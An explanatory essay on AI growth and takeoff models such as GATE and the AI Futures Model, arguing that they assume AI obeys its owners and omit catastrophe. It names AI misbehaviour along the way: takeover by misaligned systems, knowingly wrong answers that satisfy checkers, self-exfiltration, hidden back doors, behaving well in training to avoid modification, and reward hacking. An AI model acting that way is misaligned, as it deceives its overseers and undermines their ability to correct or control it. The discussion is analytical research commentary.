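# Why AI growth and takeoff models contain no alignment failure or catastrophe, and what people do about it

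## How models of AI growth and takeoff work

An AI growth model is an economic model in which AI adds to labour or research and so changes how much an economy produces and how fast it grows. A related kind of model, the takeoff model, forecasts how long AI will take to go from doing a modest share of cognitive work to doing all of it, or to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task. Economists and AI forecasters use both to estimate how quickly the world might change and how much is worth spending on AI.

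Some of these models predict very fast growth. A well-known example is GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which the research organisation Epoch AI released in March 2025. According to the announcement, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), growth during the years of automation is 2 to 20 times the recent world average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, find that with GATE's default settings, growth may pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks, and 30% a year once it can do between 50 and 70% of them. In this literature, "explosive" growth means growth above 30% a year. Standard growth models also consistently predict explosive growth when AI can replace people across most or all tasks, according to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments.

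Machines able to do all the work that people do could presumably also do a great deal of harm, but no run of the GATE model includes any. Whatever settings the user picks, the machines work and a representative household consumes the proceeds. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), has a long section on the model's limitations, which covers scarce training data, the lack of competition between AI firms and much else, but does not list disaster.

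### The feedback loop

Most of these models are built around a feedback loop between investment, effective compute, automation and economic output. Companies spend money on chips, data centres and research. This increases effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company buys twice as many chips, and its researchers find a way to train the same AI with half the computation, its effective compute quadruples. More effective compute makes it possible to train AI that can do more of the tasks people do now, and to run more copies of it. Those copies work alongside people and machinery, so the economy's output rises. Part of the extra output then pays for more chips and research.

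In many takeoff models, AI also does AI research, so it can improve algorithms without waiting for the wider economy to grow. In GATE, research speeds up only as the economy spends more on it, and some AI researchers think the model is far too conservative for that reason. Automated AI research already has some basis in practice. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years.

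### The economics inside the loop

A production function is a rule that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. In a common version, doubling both the workers and the machines doubles output, while doubling the machines alone raises it by only about 26%. A society can build machines much faster than it can raise people, so in the long run the supply of workers limits growth. According to Potlogea and Ho, the main lesson of the literature on explosive growth is that AI labour can accumulate in a way that human labour cannot. Suppose machines do all the work, each dollar's worth of machines yields 50 cents of output a year, and their owners reinvest half of that. Ignoring wear and tear, the stock of machines and output both grow by 25% a year.

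Most modellers divide work into a long list of tasks and assume that AI can do more of them as effective compute grows, rather than all of them from the start. They call this task automation. If 100 workers cover 100 tasks and machines take over 50, the 50 displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, putting two workers on each. GATE lets them move immediately by default, but it also has a more restrictive setting that keeps every worker tied to their original task.

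The tasks that machines can't yet do can become bottlenecks. Say a report needs ten hours of analysis and ten hours of checking. Even if a machine does the analysis instantly, the work goes only twice as fast as long as a person has to do the checking. Economists call such tasks weak links. They also speak of Baumol effects, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that slow-improving sectors take up a growing share of an economy as other sectors improve faster. In the 2019 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out how much these tasks can limit growth. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so the economy gradually approaches full automation. Growth still stays steady, and workers earn around two thirds of all income from the shrinking set of tasks that only they can do.

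Growth modellers probably disagree most sharply about how much bottlenecks matter. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones presents simulations from a model he built with Christopher Tonetti and sums them up by saying that growth could explode, but slowly. Princeton's summary of a talk on that model puts the delay from bottlenecks at 75 years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts this work with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can run away despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough.

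GATE has bottlenecks too, but its growth rates are still enormous, probably because even a limited gain is large when it arrives within a few years. Under its default settings, machines with unlimited capacity in 30% of tasks could multiply the economy's effective labour by only about 2.5, because the other 70% would hold it back. Spread over five years, that is still a rise of 20% a year. When Potlogea and Ho turned on all three of the model's optional features that slow growth (workers who cannot change tasks, investors unsure how far automation will go, and developers who capture only part of the value of their research), growth at 40% automation was 12% a year, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the last century.

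In semi-endogenous growth models, ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes ever more research. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much work as the last. A laboratory with a fixed staff that needs one year for the first doubling will need two for the next and four for the one after. If AI does the research instead, each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The workforce then grows as fast as the work required, and every doubling takes one year. If the work required grows even slightly more slowly than the workforce, each doubling takes less time than the last.

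*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines the return on research as the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if the return is above one. The paper compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they add to the number of AI researchers, and argues that better AI without these gains cannot sustain the acceleration. Even a high return may not last, because some inputs could run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines these inputs, which include human researchers for the steps AI cannot do, computing power for experiments, and data.

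In GATE, a social planner decides how much output goes back into the loop. This imagined decision-maker chooses investment to maximise the welfare of a representative household. In the default run, the planner puts about 24% of output into AI straight away, far more than anyone spends in reality. The planner's patience depends on the discount rate, which makes later welfare count for less. At 3% a year, a gain that comes in 23 years counts for half as much as the same gain today. The planner's caution depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as the household consumes more. At a value of 1, the planner is indifferent to an even bet between doubling the household's consumption and halving it. At 2, the planner refuses any even bet to double consumption if losing would cut it by more than a third.

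### How the models developed

A quantity is exogenous if the modeller sets it from outside the model, and endogenous if the model's equations determine it. In GATE, population is exogenous because it grows at a rate fixed in advance, while investment is endogenous because the planner chooses it.

Much of the progress in these models has come from making exogenous quantities endogenous. The economist Robin Hanson put AI into a standard growth model in 2001, and in 2015 William Nordhaus, also an economist, examined whether the economy was approaching a singularity, meaning growth without bound. Aghion and colleagues then treated AI as the latest stage in 200 years of automation, but left the pace of automation exogenous in their main examples because they thought economists knew too little to model it. Ajeya Cotra came to the subject from computing. Her 2020 report on "biological anchors" used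 the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train human-level AI, then estimated when the largest training runs would be big enough if chips and algorithms improved at steady rates. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then working for the funder Open Philanthropy, made those rates depend on research spending and let AI take over part of the research before it could do everything. His report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, defines takeoff as the period between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do 100%. Davidson guessed that this gap was a factor of 10,000 in effective compute, and gave about even odds that the world would cross it in under three years. GATE later made investment a choice, and Jones and Tonetti made automation endogenous. Some newer takeoff models have dropped the comparison with the brain and start from trends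 in measured AI performance.

The models in the line from Cotra to GATE never made disaster endogenous, and they have no setting for it as an exogenous input either. The modellers are aware of the danger and write about it elsewhere. Davidson writes that AI's impact could jump when misaligned AIs realise together that they can disempower humanity, but nothing in his simulation represents this. Jones analyses catastrophic risk in a separate calculation after his growth simulations.

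### Kinds of harm

"Disaster" covers several things, and they would not all enter a model in the same place. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, sorts harms largely by who, if anyone, means to cause them.

Misuse is harm that a person intends, as when a hacker has an AI system help attack a power grid. In an accident, which Shah and colleagues call a mistake, nobody intends the harm. For example, an AI agent running the grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Shah and colleagues define it somewhat more narrowly, requiring that the system knowingly cause harm against its developer's wishes. Their example is an AI that confidently gives answers that satisfy its human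 checkers but that it knows are wrong. They also include structural risks, meaning harm that arises between many people, organisations and AI systems with no single one at fault.

Takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control over the world against the will of humans. Misalignment is the usual explanation of how this might happen, though a misaligned system may do only minor damage. Causes can also combine, as in Shah and colleagues' example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself.

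A modeller could add an accident or an act of misuse to a growth model as a loss of output or lives, and leave the rest of the loop alone. Takeover would need a deeper change, because the output would no longer go to the household whose welfare the planner maximises. Timing is another difficulty. Jones points out that weak links, which slow the benefits of AI, may speed up the risks, since breaking one link can be enough to break a chain. An AI that excels only at software could leave growth almost unchanged and still let a criminal hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, so slow growth is poor evidence that the danger is far off.

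### Four responses to the missing outcomes

Some modellers leave catastrophe out on purpose, or at least have a defence for doing so. Epoch AI says that GATE's results are conditional forecasts of what happens if certain assumptions hold, not its own predictions. On this reading, a run of GATE describes a world in which AI does what its owners want, without estimating how likely that world is.

Other people use the length of takeoff as a guide to the danger. Ten years might be long enough to find a fault in one generation of AI and fix it before the next, but three months probably would not be. Shah and colleagues reason similarly when they prepare for a period of accelerating growth that would leave very little calendar time to notice problems and react.

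A few economists include the risk of catastrophe in their models. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks under what conditions society should continue rapid AI progress when it may raise growth but may also end in human extinction. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) groups such work separately from the main growth models, along with a paper by Acemoglu and Lensman, who found that it may be best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain.

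Scenario writers add the failures themselves. They describe a takeoff as a series of dated events, sometimes using a model's output to guide the dates, then split the story into one branch where AI takes over and another where its developers slow down in time. The writer, not an equation, decides where the split comes and what leads to each outcome.

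## Where the models assume that AI serves its owners

The leading models represent AI as a quantity of labour, which has no aims of its own, and no equation in them states that AI is obedient. This is true of Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023), GATE (2025), and the AI Futures Model, which a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. In all three, AI's work adds to people's work, and the total counts towards output or research.

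### AI as extra labour

The Full Takeoff Model, the simulation behind Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, splits effective compute into how much money developers spend on computation, how much computation a dollar buys, and how efficiently algorithms use it. Automation speeds up all three. According to the report, AI starts to significantly affect hardware and software progress once it has automated about 25% of cognitive tasks.

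Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. If 1% of all pay for cognitive work was for writing emails, writing emails makes up 1% of cognitive tasks. He counts AI as able to do a task if organisations could profitably hand it over to AI within a year of making this a priority. This test covers skill and cost but not trustworthiness.

He then combines human and AI work in a single formula:

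Cognitive output = L^(1−f) × C^f

Here L is human labour, C is the labour of AI systems, and f is the share of tasks that AI has automated. When f is one half, quadrupling AI labour doubles cognitive output. Davidson measures this output as the number of remote human workers who would produce the same value. He intends the formula to cover every kind of AI, from simple tools to autonomous agents. An agent with hidden goals that differ from its owner's therefore adds to C exactly as an aligned one does, and more AI labour always raises output.

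In the report, Davidson guesses that AI would have to be able to do more than 70% of cognitive tasks before it could threaten humanity's existence by seeking power, because it would need to master whole fields such as hacking, social manipulation or military strategy. The simulation already tracks that share, but when a run passes 70% on its way to 100%, the formula stays the same and the AI systems keep working as before. Davidson adds that his analysis of automation is much less relevant if the danger comes from earlier systems that excel at a few tasks.

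He also describes an extreme case in which regulation keeps AI out of the economy until a misaligned system suddenly disempowers humanity. The simulation includes neither the delay nor the takeover.

The AI Futures Model is narrower: it leaves out most of the economy and follows research at the leading AI company through three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the second, AI acquires "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI improves itself and either reaches superintelligence or slows down as new ideas become too hard to find.

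One part of the model combines human coders and AI agents into what the AI Futures Project calls aggregate coding labour, and uses it to calculate the "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The group also has a simpler version that a reader can work out by hand. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put the uplift in mid-2026 at 2, meaning engineers work twice as fast with AI. An uplift of 1 would mean AI makes no difference, so he looks at the amount above 1, which he thinks doubles every five months. He expects the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

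Uplift measures speed, so an AI agent that writes working software with a hidden back door raises it as much as an agent that writes the same software without one. The treatment of research taste depends even more on the AI's good faith, because the AI chooses the experiments. The model includes how valuable those experiments are for making AI more capable, but not whether the AI chooses them for the company's purposes or its own. A takeoff model can avoid this assumption. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* describes one in the same family that splits AI labour into cooperative and uncooperative pools, so loss of control is a possible outcome.

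### From one task to the household's welfare

GATE is more explicit about what AI's output is for, so the assumption is easier to find. Its equations start with the work done on a single task and end with the welfare of the representative household. For each task i that AI has automated, the amount of work is

Tᵢ = Lᵢ + Nᵢ

or human workers plus AI workers. For a task that AI can't yet do, it is Lᵢ alone. The plus sign makes an AI worker a perfect replacement for a person: ten people and ninety AI workers do exactly as much as a hundred people.

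AI workers in GATE need only computing power. They draw no wages and consume no goods, and when the social planner moves computing power to another task, the workers it was running disappear from the old one. In its documentation for GATE, Epoch AI sets the minimum for one worker at 10¹⁵ operations a year on the easiest task and 10²⁴ on the hardest, a figure it based loosely on the human brain. GATE starts in 2025 with 10²⁸ operations a year for running AI, which would be enough for 10,000 workers on the hardest task if anyone could already train an AI to do it.

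GATE then combines all the tasks into one quantity of effective labour, T:

T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

Effective labour is calculated by raising the amount of work on each task to the power ρ, adding up the results, and raising the sum to the power 1/ρ. The substitution parameter, ρ, controls how easily extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. When ρ is below zero, extra work can do so only to a limited extent. Suppose ρ is −1 and effective labour starts at 100, with equal work on every task. If AI then does unlimited work on half the tasks and nobody changes jobs, effective labour rises only to 200, because work on the other half hasn't increased.

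Effective labour produces output, Y, together with ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, K, and things that nobody can make more of, such as land, F:

Y = T^(1−α−μ) K^α F^μ

The exponents add up to one, and each measures how strongly output responds to its input. If α is one third and μ is zero, doubling effective labour raises output by about 59%. The full equation in the technical paper, *GATE*, also includes a multiplier for general productivity, which the modellers hold constant.

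So far the equations would describe an economy run by anyone. The assumption about whom AI serves becomes explicit in the budget, which limits how the planner can use the output:

consumption + computing hardware + hardware research + software research + ordinary capital ≤ Y

Everything that AI workers help to produce is available for these five uses, and none of them provides for anything an AI system might want. Four of the uses are investments made only to raise later output, so whatever the planner does not waste eventually reaches the household as consumption.

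The planner chooses the path that maximises the household's welfare over all future time:

∫₀^∞ e^(−(β−g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) dt

In this formula, c is consumption per person at time t, β is the discount rate, g is population growth and η is relative risk aversion. The fraction converts consumption into welfare, and the term in front of it applies the discount rate, adjusted for population growth. The integral adds up the results from today onwards without end, since the household never dies. Consumption is the only thing that can make the household better or worse off.

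At each moment, the planner in GATE chooses consumption, the four investments, how much computing power to use for training AI and for running it on each task, and where people work. AI systems therefore decide nothing. Human workers also go where the planner sends them, and never strike or steal. GATE idealises both, but people belong to the household and share in its consumption, while AI workers only contribute to it. The modellers chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets will work, and nothing in the paper suggests that they were taking a position on whether AI will be obedient.

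Many economists' models do allow some people to lose from AI. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, machines also take over tasks in order of complexity, and wages collapse if machines can eventually do everything. People who live on their wages could then be much worse off, which can't happen to GATE's single household. But what the workers lose goes to the owners of capital, and the machines still do what those owners want.

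### Where a failure would have to enter

The simplest failure to add to GATE is theft. If AI systems kept a share d of output Y for their own purposes, the household's budget for consumption and investment would fall from Y to (1−d)Y. A constant d would work just like a tax. To represent misalignment, the modeller would have to make d depend on the AI systems, for instance by having it rise as they take over more tasks and fall when the planner spends money on making them safer. The planner would then have a reason to stop automating at some point. The modeller would also have to decide what the AI systems do with their share. If they bought chips and ran more copies of themselves, d would grow even if people made no further mistakes.

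Extinction would end the integral at an unknown date instead of letting it run forever. To include it, the modeller would need a hazard rate, which is the probability per year of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. At a constant 1% a year, the household would have about a 60% chance of surviving 50 years, so its welfare in the fiftieth year would have about 60% of its current weight. If the hazard rate rose with AI's abilities, the planner would have to weigh growth against survival.

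If a model included a takeover, the planner would choose investment and consumption until some date. After that, an AI system with a different goal would choose them, and the household would get whatever was left over. This is probably the hardest failure to add, because someone has to specify the AI system's goal. It would also need a different solution method, because GATE's software searches for the path that gives the household the most welfare and has no second decision-maker with its own objective.

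### What the existing settings can imitate

Users can change many settings in GATE. None produces theft, extinction or takeover by AI, but a few can imitate part of the effect.

The discount rate is the closest thing in these models to a risk of extinction. Raising it by one percentage point changes the planner's choices in the same way as a constant extinction risk of about 1% a year, because both reduce the weight of later welfare by the same proportion. But this implied risk is the same whether the planner builds powerful AI or none, so it makes the planner care less about the future without giving any reason to prefer safer AI. The household also stays alive in every year of the results.

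A user of GATE can imitate sabotage by raising the computing power each AI worker needs. A 25% increase causes the same loss as sabotage that cancels out a fifth of the AI workforce's effort. But the lost effort disappears from the model, so the AI systems can't use it against anyone. The planner can also make up for it by buying more chips.

The optional add-ons don't represent AI acting against its owners either. The restriction on workers changing tasks concerns the people whom AI displaces. Another add-on, the research wedge, reduces the effect of research spending, so that at a setting of 5 a dollar has about the effect of 20 cents. The wedge represents the benefit other companies get by learning from a company's discoveries, not theft. Because companies capture only part of the value of what they discover, they probably spend less on research than would be best for everyone. The model's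 planner would otherwise take all the benefits into account, and the wedge is a rough way to make it spend less too.

The remaining add-on makes investors uncertain about how far automation can go. They might start with a 50% probability that AI will never do more than half of all tasks, 30% that it will stop at 80%, and 20% that it will do everything. When automation passes the halfway point, they drop the first possibility and spread its probability over the other two. All the possibilities follow the same path until they level off, so the worst that investors can fear is that AI will be less useful than they hoped. Even that never happens, because every simulation follows the most optimistic of these paths.

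GATE includes one physical danger. Heat from unlimited computing could do great damage to the environment, so Epoch AI caps computation at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year by default. It based this figure on the assumption that computers could use energy equal to at most 1% of what the Earth gives off. Because the cap prevents the damage, the model's planner never has to weigh more computing power against a hotter planet. That is unusual for an integrated assessment model, which is what the paper calls GATE. The term comes from climate economics, where Nordhaus and others built models in which production warms the planet and the warming destroys part of production. GATE includes no such loss from harm done by AI.

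The GATE paper suggests that users could limit the size of training runs, or tax hardware, to see how such policies change the pace of automation. In the default version, a limit on training can never make the household better off, because the planner has already found the best available path and the limit can only rule paths out. A user can therefore measure how much worse off a limit makes the household, but any benefit from caution is zero by construction.

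### What the modellers and reviewers list as missing

The GATE paper is open about its weaknesses. Apart from uncertainty about the numbers that go into the model, it lists seven structural limitations:

- General productivity stays constant, so AI can't speed up research in other fields, such as medicine or materials.
- Effective compute puts all progress in algorithms on a single scale, although a cheaper way to do old tasks is different from a breakthrough that makes new ones possible.
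- The model ignores the supply, cost and quality of training data.
- Displaced workers either move to new tasks immediately or can't move at all.
- A single planner replaces competing companies, so the model has no market power, no prices or wages, and no strategic decisions about when to release AI.
- The range of tasks never changes, and tasks differ only in how hard they are to automate.
- Some bottlenecks are missing, such as laws that might reserve certain jobs for people.

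Misalignment and catastrophe are not on the list. Nearly all seven items matter to the modellers because they could make the results too fast or slow, or too large or small. For example, according to the paper, leaving out other research may make its growth estimates too cautious, while leaving out data may make automation arrive too early. The lack of competition is the most relevant to safety, since companies in a race may cut corners, but the paper lists it because modelling a planner may misrepresent the pace and pattern of AI progress.

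One outside reviewer, the economist Ben Golub, did raise the possibility of serious harm. In a review published by Epoch AI, he wrote that AI research has negative externalities, meaning harms to people other than those who cause them. His examples were political instability and loss of control of weapons and biological hazards. The companies that decide how much to invest do not bear these harms, so he thought it was not obvious that they do too little research, and that slowing down might be good for society. He did not mention AI systems with goals of their own.

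Golub recommended adding taxes and subsidies to the model, and called this the easiest next step for other researchers. A tax would suit harms that resemble pollution, where more AI means more damage, because it makes companies take the damage into account. But such a tax corrects the difference between a company's gains and society's. GATE doesn't count damage from AI when it measures society's gains, so the best tax for this purpose would be zero. Researchers would first have to subtract the harm from output or from the household's welfare.

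Replacing the planner with competing companies wouldn't solve the problem either. Golub points out that a sufficiently complete set of markets would reach the same solution as the planner, apart from the side effects of research. His one real disagreement with the paper was over its claim that AI lets an economy accumulate labour. He thinks algorithms and specialised hardware accumulate, while companies switch individual AI workers on and off as needed. This is probably the better description of how GATE works, and it makes the assumption that AI serves its owners easier to see, because every AI worker stops when its owner wants it to.

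Another review, Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, is by Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. His covering comments do not mention misalignment. They focus on how fast AI could improve, and his main complaint is that GATE makes "fatal assumptions" that in effect ignore superhuman performance. Leaving out superhuman performance also matters for safety, because people who worry about takeover usually have in mind systems that can out-think those in charge of them. An AI worker in GATE can't do this, since it is defined by the computing power needed to match one person at one task, and even the most advanced AI in the model amounts to a very large number of ordinary workers.

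The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update, also in 2026, changed what the forecasts cover. The group had implied that they allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention, but some of its forecasters had been excluding them. All the forecasts now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. This excludes many of the ways people might respond to danger. For example, the forecasts would not apply if governments halted the largest training runs after an AI system caused a frightening accident.

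Alignment does come up in the same update, as a possible cause of delay. One of the three forecasters thinks that "epistemics and alignment" may be the bottleneck for the Automated Coder. If technical skill is of little use without reliability, and reliability improves more slowly, the uplift from AI may grow more slowly than the trend suggests. He listed this among several considerations before lowering the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. The other two forecasters also describe adjustments to timing, for reasons that include data shortages, unknown errors in the model and the automation of hardware research.

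The update also added an explicit simulation of how the leading company trains its next AI system, partly to estimate how much limits on computing power would slow development. The model can't show whether AI would be any safer after such a delay.

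## The case for leaving catastrophe out

Economists can use a growth model to estimate how the economy would change if AI worked as intended, which is a narrower question than what AI will do to the world. The best defence of leaving catastrophe out starts with the point that such an estimate can be right even if AI later goes badly wrong. In the same way, a company can correctly estimate what a drug would earn if regulators approved it, and then fail to get approval.

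Epoch AI's guidance to users is close to this defence. Epoch AI calls GATE's results conditional forecasts, recommends the model for studying the general pattern of automation, and warns that its numbers are much less reliable. It also explicitly states one condition, that AI improves only through more computing hardware and better algorithms. It does not state that AI stays under human control, so anyone making this defence has to add that condition.

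### Reasons to leave it out

One reason to leave catastrophe out is division of labour. A traffic engineer forecasts how many cars will use a new bridge, and a structural engineer uses that forecast to estimate the chance that the bridge will collapse. Similarly, someone who studies AI risk could take the path of computing power from GATE and estimate the danger at each point along it. Epoch AI built GATE in separate modules partly so that other researchers could reuse them with different assumptions. This division works less well if the danger changes the path. If drivers avoid a bridge that looks unsafe, the traffic engineer needs the structural report too. Likewise, investors or governments might slow AI down if they thought it dangerous.

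Another reason is that there are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a probability of disaster. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts this figure, which anyone with the same records could check, with "P(doom)", the probability that AI wipes out humanity. Even ten years without a takeover would be weak evidence that the risk is low, since a world with a 5% chance of takeover every year would still have a 60% chance of getting through them.

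This argument would be stronger if growth modellers held the rest of their work to the same standard. In *GATE*, Epoch AI says there is very little evidence for setting many key parameters, including those for research and for how computing power leads to automation. The modellers made rough estimates anyway and let users change them. They could have done the same with a hazard rate, although trends in chips and algorithms give the other estimates a starting point.

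A third worry is that whoever adds a risk term can choose the result. Suppose advanced AI would bring 20 units of benefit and a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, building the AI has an expected gain of about 10 units. If the chance is 5%, it has an expected loss of about 31. When nobody can show which probability is right, the recommendation depends on the author's opinion, but the equations make it look like a finding. Leaving the term out gives the same recommendation as setting it to zero, so it avoids this problem only if nobody treats the output as advice.

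Finally, modeling a simplified, well-understood world can teach us things that also hold outside it. Defenders sometimes compare this to exploratory engineering, which LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* describes as designing things to understand what future technology could produce, rather than to make them as ordinary engineers do.

At least one of GATE's results probably carries over in this way. In the model, enormous spending on chips and data centres comes before AI produces much value, because of the returns expected later. This result depends on what investors expect from AI, not on what it eventually does. If they wrongly expected it to stay obedient, they would build the same data centres. Results about how rich the household becomes don't carry over, because they depend on AI actually staying obedient. GATE is also a poor guide to the period when AI is most powerful, because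 it leaves out superhuman performance. Once AI can do every task that people do, the model's planner stops using computing power for training.

### The debate over GATE's release

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone, but he still took the GATE model seriously. He noted that it ignores the chance of losing control of AI. If that risk and other threats to human survival are assumed away, he finds very high growth highly plausible, provided AI keeps improving and people direct it towards human benefit. When he listed objections to forecasts of rapid growth, he set extinction aside as true but beside the point, because the model describes what would follow if it didn't happen. He was more worried that GATE leaves out regulation and other legal and social obstacles, which he thought would matter most in a world without a takeoff.

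One commenter could not see the point of releasing a report that assumes extinction doesn't happen. The commenter thought more ordinary problems weren't worth the time, because extinction would be so much worse than almost anything else and so little money goes towards preventing it. The commenter did not mean this as a strong criticism, and was mostly puzzled by Epoch AI's view of the world.

Another commenter answered with the comparison to exploratory engineering, and added that individual steps in research are hard to value, even when the research as a whole is very useful. This is a good reason to tolerate models of unlikely worlds. But the complaint was about priorities, and the reply doesn't show that building GATE was a better use of several researchers' time than studying how AI might fail.

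A similar dispute arose over Epoch AI's podcast. A defender argued that most listeners already knew the arguments about AI risk, and that repeating them in everything the organisation produced would be preachy. That defence suits a specialist podcast better than a model meant for economists and policymakers, many of whom may never have come across those arguments.

### If misalignment is unlikely or manageable

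The omission would matter little if AI were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Three people who worked on GATE hold roughly this view: Ege Erdil, who started the project; Tamay Besiroglu, who coordinated it; and Matthew Barnett, who worked on the text and the parameter settings. They later founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a commercial interest in the question.

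*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained by anything like current methods would develop alien goals and, once powerful enough, kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The essay appeared eight months after GATE and doesn't discuss the model, so it doesn't explain why GATE has no catastrophe in it.

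Barnett and his co-authors mainly object that there is too little evidence that AI systems are secretly hostile. They argue that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in its training, and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. The bad behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares list, such as blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, seems to them more human than alien. They compare suspecting friendly AI systems of secret hostility to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies wants to poison the office, which is possible but not plausible without specific evidence.

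They also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution. Evolution gave people tastes that would have been hard to predict, such as a liking for ice cream, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI unpredictable goals. But evolution can only shape a brain through genes, which contain nothing a person learns during life. Gradient descent, the method used to train AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They liken this to the way people learn. A child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

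The argument that matters most for growth models is about trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will get only one try, because nobody could correct a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone. Barnett and his co-authors expect a long middle period in which AI can resist control in some situations but can't take over the world. Microsoft is already in that position, because nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't conquer humanity. They argue that developers could find and fix problems during this period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, making AIs safer "through continuous iteration and adjustment". They call flattery and reward hacking, in which AI gets a good score by cheating, "certainly concerning", and think such familiar problems are a far more plausible risk than extinction.

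One reader commenting on a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected that some dangers may not appear until AI is very capable. For example, an AI might behave well in training only to avoid being changed, and today's systems may not do this well enough for anyone to see what it would lead to. Another pointed out that human-like goals aren't reassuring, since a superintelligent person with selfish aims could also cause a disaster. The case for trial and error also depends on the middle period lasting long enough for developers to notice problems, and on their wanting to fix them.

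Even if the essay is right about all of this, a low probability of catastrophe isn't enough to make the omission minor. A 1% chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations.

### Climate models as a test case

Climate economists have argued about left-out catastrophes for much longer. In their integrated assessment models, the loss from warming usually comes from a formula called a damage function. The one in Nordhaus's model, DICE, multiplies output by

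1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

where T is warming in degrees Celsius, and π₁ and π₂ set how much damage it does. Modellers choose these two numbers so that warming of 2 to 4°C costs a few percent of output.

The economist Robert Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called climate-economy models "close to useless" for policy analysis. He argued that no theory or data supports the formula they use to turn warming into lost output, and that applying it to 5 or 7°C is meaningless. If the formula has only a squared temperature term, set so that 2°C of warming reduces output by 2%, then 7°C reduces it by 20%. If the term is cubed instead, with the same loss at 2°C, the loss at 7°C is 47%. Evidence from moderate warming can't show which version is closer to the truth. Yet Pindyck thinks the possibility of catastrophe is the main reason to cut emissions sharply, because at ordinary discount rates the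 most likely damage is too small and distant to justify doing so. Stern (2013), in *The Structure of Economic Modeling of the Potential Impacts of Climate Change*, wrote that many economic models come "close to excluding the possibility of catastrophic outcomes".

Martin Weitzman, another economist, showed why ignorance may be a reason to worry more. Warming sets off changes that cause further warming, and feedbacks of total strength f multiply the initial warming by 1/(1−f). The multiplier is 5 when f is 0.8 and 10 when f is 0.9, so a small error in f can produce a large error in predicted warming. According to Pindyck, Weitzman found in 2009 that uncertainty about such parameters can produce a fat tail, which means that the probability of extreme warming falls only slowly as the temperature rises. The chance of catastrophe is then relatively high, which suggests that cutting emissions is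 very valuable. Pindyck disagreed that a fat tail alone justifies this conclusion. Still, Weitzman's result counts against leaving out AI catastrophe for lack of data, since it implies that poor data can make the worst outcomes matter more.

*The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2015) sets out how defenders of the models reply to critics. They say that all models simplify, and that modellers can deal with uncertainty by running a model many times with randomly drawn values. They also say that an imperfect model is better than none, and that experts who do without one still have a model in their heads, so it is better to write it down. Pindyck answered that random draws don't help when nobody knows which values are likely or even which equation is right. He once tried three plausible distributions for future warming with the same average and spread, and got very different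 estimates of how much society should pay to prevent that warming.

Pindyck also thought modellers had so much freedom that they could get almost any result they wanted. Nordhaus put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $11, while Nicholas Stern's results implied more than $200, mainly because Stern gave much more weight to the future.

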